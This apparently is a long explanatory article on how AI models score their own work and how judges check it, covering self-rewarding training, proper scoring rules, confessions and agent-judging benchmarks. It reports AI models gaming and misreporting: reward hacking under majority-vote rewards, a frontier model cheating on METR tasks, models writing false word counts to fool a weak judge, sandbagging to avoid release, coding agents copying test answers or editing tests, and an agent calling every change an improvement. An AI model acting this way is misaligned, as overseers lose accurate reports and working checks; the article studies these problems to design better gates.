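Yuan and colleagues ran only two self-rewarding rounds and left open whether reward hacking would appear. To decide when to stop training, they had Claude 2, another company's model, compare each version's answers with earlier ones. This outside check may have helped prevent a decline.

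Self-rewarding training can work well when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) trained models on their own verdicts about number puzzles and integrals. They report significant gains that agreed with formal checks. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 also wrote its own practice problems, it improved by 8% and overtook GPT-4o on integration. A model can check an integral by differentiating it, but there is no equivalent test for a report.

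Agreement among a model's own answers can also serve as a self-score. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem several times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. They expected this to work as long as the majority answer was more accurate than a single attempt, which is often true at first.

Training can also entrench errors. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for a simplified case, that rewarding a model's most likely answer eventually makes the model give that answer every time, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one problem 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, with these figures reversed for a second problem. Training would raise its accuracy to 100% on the first problem and lower it to zero on the second. Average accuracy would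 rise from 40% to 50% and then stop, and the model would give the same answer every time on each problem.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites Shafayat and colleagues as finding that performance can improve at first and then collapse, as a model rewarded for matching its own majority answers learns to exploit them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained this way on science problems. By step 846, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

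Entrenched errors don't fully explain this, because the model also abandoned answers it could still work out. A likely reason is that giving every problem the same answer is the easiest way to guarantee agreement. Later methods try to intervene before the model settles on a wrong majority answer, but they still base the reward on the model's own answers.

### Cheating in a 2026 frontier model

Cheating can make even an outside test hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any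 other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. An acceptance gate based only on passing tests would count the cheating as success.

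The result doesn't show that optimisation against a score taught the model to cheat. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. If future models show much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

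## Can a model be rewarded for scoring itself honestly?

A developer can reward a model for scoring itself honestly if someone later finds out whether the work was good and the score affects the reward only through its accuracy. Using the score to decide whether to accept the work tends to violate both conditions. A higher score gets the work accepted, which often brings its own reward, and owners seldom check rejected work.

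In forecasting theory, a scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment or a penalty. The rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect to do better by stating the probability they believe than by stating any other. In the report pipeline, let the self-score r be the stated probability that the report is good, and let the belief p be the probability that the model's information supports. The theory applies even if the model doesn't want anything, because training makes behavior that earns more reward more common.

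The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The penalty is the squared difference between r and the outcome, which is 1 for a good report and 0 for a faulty one. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the model can reduce its expected penalty on a given report only by moving the score closer to its belief. If p is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest score and 0.28 for a score of 0.8. Exaggerating by 0.2 adds 0.04, the square of 0.2.

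A scoring rule can look fair without being proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between score and outcome, a model that honestly reported 0.6 would receive an average penalty of 0.48, but it could lower that to 0.40 by reporting 1.

### A bonus for passing

Suppose that the gate accepts reports with a self-score of t or more, and that acceptance earns a bonus B. A model whose belief is below t can score the report honestly and forgo the bonus. It can also give a score of exactly t and collect B, at an extra expected penalty of (t − p)². The exaggeration pays when

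(t − p)² < B, or in other words when p > t − √B.

With t = 0.8 and B = 0.04, the square root of B is 0.2, so every belief above 0.6 passes.

| Belief that the report is good | Extra penalty for a score of 0.8 | Net gain from a score of 0.8 | Best score to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0375 | 0.80 |
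| 0.90 | – | – | 0.90 (passes honestly) |

The owner set the threshold at 0.8, but in effect it is 0.6. Suppose the model's beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With honest scores, the gate would accept 20% of reports, and 90% of those would be good. With the bonus, it accepts 40%, and 80% of those are good. Half of the accepted reports have a score of exactly 0.8, and only 70% of that half are good. No report scores between 0.6 and 0.8, so the owner can look for a pile of scores at the threshold with a gap just below it.

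Because of the square root, even a small bonus lowers the effective threshold substantially. The largest possible Brier penalty is 1, and a bonus of just 0.01 lowers the threshold by 0.1. Reducing that shift to 0.01 would take a penalty 100 times as heavy. With a bonus above 0.64, the model gains by passing a report that is certain to be faulty.

An owner who knows the size of the bonus can compensate by raising the threshold. If B is 0.04 and the threshold is 1, beliefs above 0.8 pass, as the owner intended. But if B is 0.09, even a threshold of 1 lets through beliefs as low as 0.7. A threshold of 1 also means that every accepted report has the same score, so the owner can't safely use the score both to decide acceptance and to distinguish a report that is 81% likely to be good from one that is 99% likely.

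Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed forecasters who have a stake in decisions based on their forecasts. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall from a relative of the weather forecaster. An ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee an honest forecast, but the mayor can remove the incentive to misreport by deducting from the forecaster's payment whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

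For a model in training, the equivalent is to give no reward for acceptance. It is hard to find every way in which acceptance is rewarded. Training on accepted outputs, or keeping whichever prompt passes most often, can act as a bonus even though nobody has specified a value for B. Boutilier proves that if the decision maker knows the forecaster's gain only to within δ, the forecast can differ from the forecaster's belief by up to √(2δ/m), where m measures how sharply the penalty curves. For the Brier rule, m is 2, so an overlooked bonus of B can move the score by up to √B, as in the example above.

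He also considers cheaper measures. An exaggeration does harm only if it changes the decision, so the penalty needs to be steep only near the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, because the forecaster can still guess the threshold.

Another option is to replace the sharp threshold with a gate that accepts each report with a probability equal to its score. With a bonus of 0.04, the best score for the model to report is then p + 0.02 for nearly every belief p. Scores are too high by the same small amount, which the owner can subtract. But the pipeline delivers about a third of the reports that have only a 30% chance of being good, and rejects some of the best ones.

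### When nobody checks rejected work

Removing the bonus isn't enough if the owner learns the outcome only for accepted work. Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option and a decision maker then chooses one. The other options have no results, so nobody can score the forecasts about them.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%, and earns money by improving the forecast for whichever developer the manager hires. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast hasn't changed. If the expert pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, and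 the expert collects the reward for correcting A's figure. The expert has no preference between the developers, and has an incentive to lie only because nobody sees how the developer who wasn't hired would have done.

Because rejected reports produce no results to score against, an acceptance gate can push scores up or down. Suppose the model's reward is a fixed amount c minus the Brier penalty for each accepted report, and nothing for rejected ones. If c is 0, an accepted report can only reduce the total reward, so the model does best by scoring every doubtful report low enough to be rejected. If c is 1, even a report that is certain to be faulty brings a reward of 0.36 with a score of 0.8, so the model does best by getting every report accepted. In ordinary forecasting, the fixed amount makes no difference because the forecaster receives it whatever the forecast.

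Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule could make every expert in a decision market honest if the decision maker always chose the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended this result, showing that strict honesty is possible only if every option has some probability of being chosen, however bad its forecast. The scoring rule must also divide the payment by that probability, so the payment for an option chosen one time in 20 is multiplied by 20. The expert's expected payment then doesn't depend on which option the decision maker is likely to choose.

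In the report pipeline, the owner could check all accepted reports and a random 5% of rejected ones, and multiply the penalties on the rejected ones by 20. A faulty rejected report with a score of 0.7 would then incur a penalty of 9.8 if checked and none otherwise. The average is still 0.49, the ordinary Brier penalty, but individual penalties vary widely. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of a check approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also identifies small probabilities as a problem, and adds that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse.

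Credibility is also a problem, because a manager who has promised to hire the slower developer now and then will be tempted to break that promise. This is less of a problem for reports, since a reviewer can grade a rejected report without sending it to the user. The quality of a trading strategy or a medical treatment, however, may become clear only in use.

Random checks don't remove the effect of a bonus for acceptance. The theory of decision markets assumes that experts care only about their payments for forecasting, but a model with this bonus is also rewarded when its work is accepted.

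### Paying for the decision to submit

An owner who needs only a good decision can ask for less than a probability. Let the model either submit a report or withhold it. Withholding earns 0, submitting a good report earns 1, and submitting a faulty one costs t/(1 − t). The expected reward for submitting is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Required probability that the report is good | Cost of submitting a faulty report |
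|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

Withheld reports don't need checking, because withholding earns the same whether or not the report was good. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about human experts. If a decision maker asks one expert only to recommend an option, not to give a forecast for each, then for a broad class of preferences the decision maker can reward the expert for naming the best option without ever choosing at random.

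The owner can also keep honest scores for the accepted work. In the earlier scheme, where the reward is c minus the Brier penalty, setting c to t(1 − t) makes the expected reward zero for a model whose belief is exactly at the threshold. With t = 0.8, c is 0.16, so a report scored at 0.8 earns 0.12 if it is good and loses 0.48 if it is faulty, the same 1 to 4 ratio as in the table. A model does best with an honest score if its belief is above 0.8, and with any score that fails if its belief is below 0.8. The owner learns nothing more about the rejected reports, which is consistent with the theorem about decision markets.

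Rewarding submission is less sensitive to an overlooked bonus. Scaling the rewards so that the best and worst results again differ by 1 makes this rule comparable with the Brier rule. A good report then earns 1 − t, a faulty one loses t, and the expected reward is p − t. A bonus of B lowers the effective threshold by B, so a bonus of 0.04 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.76, compared with 0.6 under the Brier rule. Under the Brier rule, a slight exaggeration barely reduces the expected reward, but here the expected loss grows in proportion to how far p is below t. Boutilier found the same difference between penalties that curve smoothly and penalties with a corner at the decision boundary.

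The result holds only if withholding is worth exactly zero. If the pipeline marks an unfinished task as a failure, as *Blueprint Mode v39* does after three rounds, withholding carries a penalty. In the scaled version, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. If withholding leads to an unpenalized retry worth 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.9.

The effective threshold also depends on how the owner checks the work. If the check misses a quarter of the faulty reports and the owner pays for those as if they were good, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.73. If the owner checks only one report in ten and pays in full for the rest, a faulty report earns 0.5 on average, so the model gains most by submitting everything. Paying only for checked reports avoids this, because it reduces the expected gains and losses in the same proportion.

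None of these schemes makes the model's beliefs accurate. A model that overlooks a missing section and honestly believes its report is 95% likely to be good will still submit it.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Researchers have begun to use proper scoring rules in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted to correct a weakness in the usual way of training models to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a confident error. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

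reward = correctness − (q − correctness)².

The training software compares the answer with a known one and sets correctness to 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, the expected reward is therefore highest when the model reports its confidence honestly, with q equal to p. When confidence is honest, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

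The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only for calibration may learn to do this. The scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper too, but its penalties have no upper limit. With the same correctness reward, a model that reports its confidence honestly would earn more from an answer it knows is wrong (a reward of 0) than from one with a 50% chance of being correct (an expected reward of −0.19).

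They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained a version with the correctness reward alone, and a separate classifier to predict whether that version's answers were correct. The table shows results on HotpotQA and the average over six other question sets.

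| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone left the stated confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy. But RLCR improved discrimination, which a gate depends on, much less than it improved calibration. On HotpotQA, the token probability of the correctness-trained model's answers was badly calibrated but had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence (0.69).

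Most of the calibration gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was still only 0.09.

In a second experiment, on maths problems, RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary training and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. The separate classifier reached 0.78, as did RLCR when the model was first trained on examples of careful uncertainty analysis. With those examples, however, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without them.

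Calibration was also worse on question sets outside the training material, where RLCR's calibration error was about 0.2 and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An owner who trains a model this way on one type of report would need new outside evidence before trusting its scores on another. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, also builds on the Brier score, but it takes a stated confidence from both the reasoning and the final answer.

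RLCR's reward doesn't depend on whether the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold, so the model earns no bonus for exaggerating it. After training, the owner can use that confidence to decide whether to accept an answer. But if later training rewards the model for getting answers accepted, exaggerating will earn a bonus again.

### Does learning to solve problems teach a model to check them?

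Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether models that get better at solving problems also get better at checking their own answers. If they do, owners could wait for stronger models and skip the special rewards for self-checking. The researchers trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems, and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Reference answers decided the reward in both cases.

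The judging data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Without this balance, a model that solved most of its problems could have earned a high reward by calling every solution correct. The table shows how accurately each model then judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
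| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve a model's checking to the same degree. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to judge, so the gap may narrow with size. Training to judge also made the models better at solving. Averaged over six maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge solved 38.4% of problems, using about a quarter as much text as the one trained to solve, which solved 38.9%. Training a model to check itself honestly therefore needn't make it worse at the work, at least where reference answers exist.

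### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs, like reports, usually have no reference answer to compare against. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs, score them, and revise them until it could find no more faults. Without such training, a proof-writing model tended to pass its own flawed proofs.

They first trained a separate judge, the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. The further its prediction was from their score, the lower its reward.

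The verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier gave those ratings, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from mathematicians would be.

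The proof-writing model, the generator, then had to write a proof followed by an analysis and a self-score. Its reward, provided that it followed the required format, was

0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z.

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the rating of the analysis multiplied by (1 − d), where d is the distance between the self-score and the verifier's score. The table gives the total reward when the analysis earns full marks.

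| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-score 0 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator gives it a self-score of 0, and nothing if the generator gives it full marks. In every row, the accurate self-score earns the most. The proof's quality still affects the reward more than the accuracy of the self-score does, so the generator can't increase its reward by deliberately writing a bad proof and scoring it accurately. For example, a proof with a 10% chance of earning full marks and a 90% chance of earning 0 receives an average reward of about 0.29 when submitted with a self-score of 0, compared with 0.24 for a proof that is certain to fail.

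The self-score is not a calibrated probability, because R_Z uses the plain distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a proof is either perfect or worthless and the analysis earns full marks, the best self-score is 1 whenever the chance of perfection exceeds 50%. A self-score of 1 may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong, yet it ends the revisions when the trained model is in use.

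Shao and colleagues tested this revision loop on the 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, running 32 separate series of up to eight attempts for each problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The proofs with the highest self-scores were also much better than average, so the self-scores were informative about quality. But the final verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had learned to match a verifier's scores during training. The gains show that the loop produced proofs that the verifier scored higher, but not necessarily that every accepted proof was sound.

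A more compute-intensive procedure began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each proof 64 times, and used the faults it found to write improved versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
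| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. Its proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 examinations, and for the other problems the generator usually identified real faults in its proofs. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to judge difficult work. They don't give the false acceptance rate of a single self-score, because passing 64 examinations is much harder than passing one.

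The method can also reward a false score, because the generator is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw, the generator earns full marks for calling the flawed proof perfect. Shao and colleagues started the generator's training from a copy of the verifier, so the two are closely related. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores. To produce each label, the software gathered several analyses of the proof and had the meta-verifier check any reported faults. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. The labeling depends on it being easier to confirm a reported fault than to find one.

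### Confessions

OpenAI's work on confessions, first published in late 2025, relies on the same difference in difficulty. After finishing a task, the model writes a second output, the confession, that lists what the task required and states whether its answer complied. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and receives another for admitting it.

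In terms of the earlier derivation, the model gets no bonus for giving itself a favourable verdict in a confession. If an owner used confessions to decide which outputs to accept, and then trained the model on which outputs passed, the bonus would return, because the model would lose the task reward each time it admitted a problem.

A model might still learn to deceive the judge that rewards confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. When the model then has to confess, a false denial may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But the model can show how the trick worked, and if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

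The researchers tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set the number of words for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whether or not it was true. The false labels fooled the judge, which became worse at spotting failures as training went on. Yet the accuracy of the confessions, scored by the same judge, rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model labelled the sentences of a letter with the required counts, then confessed that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

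The contrast suggests that how a developer rewards a self-report can matter more than how strong the judge is. But the word-count task is a favourable case, because anyone can check the admission by counting the words. An admission that a report's argument is weak would be harder to confirm.

Barak and colleagues found that models' confessions were more likely to be wrong when the models had misunderstood the task than when they had knowingly broken its rules. Confessions are therefore likely to miss faults that the model overlooked, as other self-scores do.

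In further tests of several kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made the model more likely to admit what it had done. But results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which a high score would prevent the model's release. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to keep its score down. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly about the requirements it lists and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

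## Does a separate or stronger judge solve the problem?

An owner who distrusts self-scores may add a judge, which can mean any of three changes. The same model can score the report in a separate role, without seeing the conversation in which it wrote the report. A different model, perhaps a stronger one, can score it. The judge can also receive outside evidence, whichever model it is.

Suppose a model writes in a report that sales rose 12% in March, but the company's database shows a 2% rise. The same model, acting as judge, may detect that the 12% conflicts with a figure on the next page. A stronger model may also flag 12% as too high for that kind of business. But if the report is consistent and the figure is plausible, only a judge that can query the database will find the error.

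### A new role or a new model

Giving the judge a new role removes the influence of the shared conversation, which seems to have caused much of the score inflation in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, but the judge still misses the errors that the generator misses.

A new model helps more if the old one was biased towards its own work, but studies disagree about how common that bias is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer, and three were close to neutral. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge favoured its own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

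Using a more capable judge doesn't reliably remove its bias toward its own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that a more capable judge was more accurate but still wrongly preferred some of its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), having the judge reason for longer didn't reduce the bias.

Models can also share a bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. A second model may therefore give a high score to a polished but faulty report for the same reasons as the first.

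### One sign-up page and three gates

Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi, two independent researchers, compared a self-score, a stronger judge and outside evidence in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They had seen the problem in a real web service, where an agent worked for about six weeks and judged its own progress. The agent accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

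In their experiment, an agent edited a website's sign-up page to get more people to sign up. A simulator calculated how many visitors would do so, based on four features of the page: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how large the button was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The same page always gave the same number, so luck could not make a change look better or worse.

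Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a gate accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and rejected ones were undone. Park and Choi ran three repetitions with each of three gates:

- The first gate relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- The second used a stronger model as the judge. It read the agent's summary, all the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and to reject by default, and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
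- The third accepted a change only if the simulator measured more sign-ups.

The agent had no access to the simulator. At the start of every run, the researchers confirmed that it could not reach a secret text stored on the simulator's network.

The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% of them were not. Under each gate, 8 of the 18 changes were improvements. The table gives the results. The page started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

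| | Agent's own claim | Stronger judge | Measured sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Improvements rejected | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Accepted changes that made things worse | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Highest sign-ups reached (average) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final sign-ups (average) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

Sign-ups ended well above the starting point under all three gates because the original page had obvious faults, which the agent began to fix in the first cycle. The gates mattered more once the easy improvements ran out. In one run with the first gate, three good changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then put customer praise above the sign-up button and added an email box and a named testimonial. It called each change an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91.

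Using the stronger judge let through fewer harmful changes than relying on the agent's own claim, but the judge also rejected three of the eight improvements. Picking nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the improvements about a third of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that this judge could tell good changes from bad ones.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a redesigned banner with a list of benefits because the design looked clean, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out the page's size and length from the files, but not how much each feature mattered to the simulated visitors, because the files didn't contain that information.

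### When the judge could see what counted as success

Park and Choi then changed the task so that one could tell from the files alone whether the work was good. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, have exactly three steps, and use between 40 and 80 words of text. Every gate received this list. Among the changes the stronger judge accepted, the share that were not improvements fell from 44% to 0%.

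In an earlier version of this test, the judge saw shortened files, did not receive the exact changes or its earlier verdicts, and had an error rate of 17%. Giving the judge more information lowered the rate, which supports the view that limited access to evidence had been the main obstacle. The bad changes were also milder in this task, since most of them had no effect.

The agent's own claim was still wrong for 50% of accepted changes. The agent had the list too, but this gate accepted its claims without checking the page against the list.

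The third gate may also have succeeded in the first experiment because it gave the agent the number of sign-ups after each verdict, which could have helped the agent choose better changes. Park and Choi tested this with a version that returned only "accept" or "reject". The page finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the counts, and the individual results overlapped. Most of the benefit seems to have come from accurate decisions, although three repetitions are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from seeing the counts.

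### How far the experiment can be trusted

This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three repetitions per gate. The third gate used the same measurement that defined an error, so its error rate had to be zero and its sign-ups could never fall. The results for the other two gates could have come out differently, so they are stronger evidence.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after registering their study plan. The draft plan counted an accepted change as an error only if it had no effect, while the new definition also counts harmful changes. The new definition is more sensible, but the result depends on it. Every bad change that the first two gates accepted in the main experiment was harmful, so all three gates would have an error rate of zero under the original definition.

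The simulated visitors are the largest limitation. With different assumptions about what visitors like, customer praise might have raised sign-ups and made the judge look much better. A judge's knowledge of real people may also help more on a real website than it did here. Park and Choi defend the simulator by citing research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measure or made it worse. That makes it believable that a judge would often misjudge such changes, but the 44% figure applies only to this simulator.

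### Cheating that is visible in the code

A judge needs less outside evidence if it only has to find a fault visible in the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and made cheating easy. An agent could open the file of test cases, copy the expected answers into its program, or edit the tests. A model then read each problem and the final program and decided whether the agent had cheated.

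The judges did well at detecting cheating. Human reviewers confirmed 12 cases among 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. Hidden tests, which the agents had not seen, added little. They flagged some honest programs that were slow or had overlooked an unusual input, and three flawed programs from Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

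The perfect detection rate is based on very few examples. Most of the cheating happened on nine problems with faulty or unfair tests, and only four or five cases occurred on the other problems. The reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating.

GPT-5 missed two cases, both on a problem where one of the tests expected a wrong answer. To pass that test, the agents had written programs that gave the wrong answer. GPT-5 had not seen the test, so the programs may have looked like honest mistakes.

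Detecting cheating is also a narrower task than judging whether work is good. On the problems with sound tests, 77.2% of Codex's submissions were honest and correct, and another 21.4% were honest but wrong. If a gate accepted every honest submission without running the tests, about 22% of the work it accepted from Codex would be faulty. For Claude Code, the figure would be about 46%.

Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in large codebases. They cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on repairs to real software than on contest problems like the ones they used.

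### The same judge with and without access

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judge with and without outside evidence, which the sign-up experiment did not do. It used 516 records of agents that had searched the web, worked with files and databases, or edited office documents. The judge either only read the record or could also run searches, query the database or open the finished document.

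The table gives each judge's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted runs that were good with the share of good runs that the judge accepted. A perfect judge scores 100. If half the runs were good, a judge that accepted every run would score 67.

| Judge | Reading only | With tools and access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.0 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
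| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 added 2 points, whereas giving GPT-5 mini access added 13. The choice of model still mattered. Shi and colleagues say judges with access consistently beat the best judges without it, but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher by reading alone than GPT-5 mini did with access. Even with access, no judge was close to perfect.

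The benefit varied widely between tasks. Access raised GPT-5 mini's score by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by only 2 on one kind of database task. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate desktop software, suggests one reason inspecting a document can help so much. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The mistake is barely visible in a screenshot, but a program that reads the file can detect it.

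On other tasks, a picture contains nearly everything the judge needs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, gave LLM judges screenshots from 931 attempts at tasks on Android phones. The best combination of model and method agreed with the human labels 90.9% of the time. The phone produced the screenshots, so the judge had evidence that did not depend on the agent's account.

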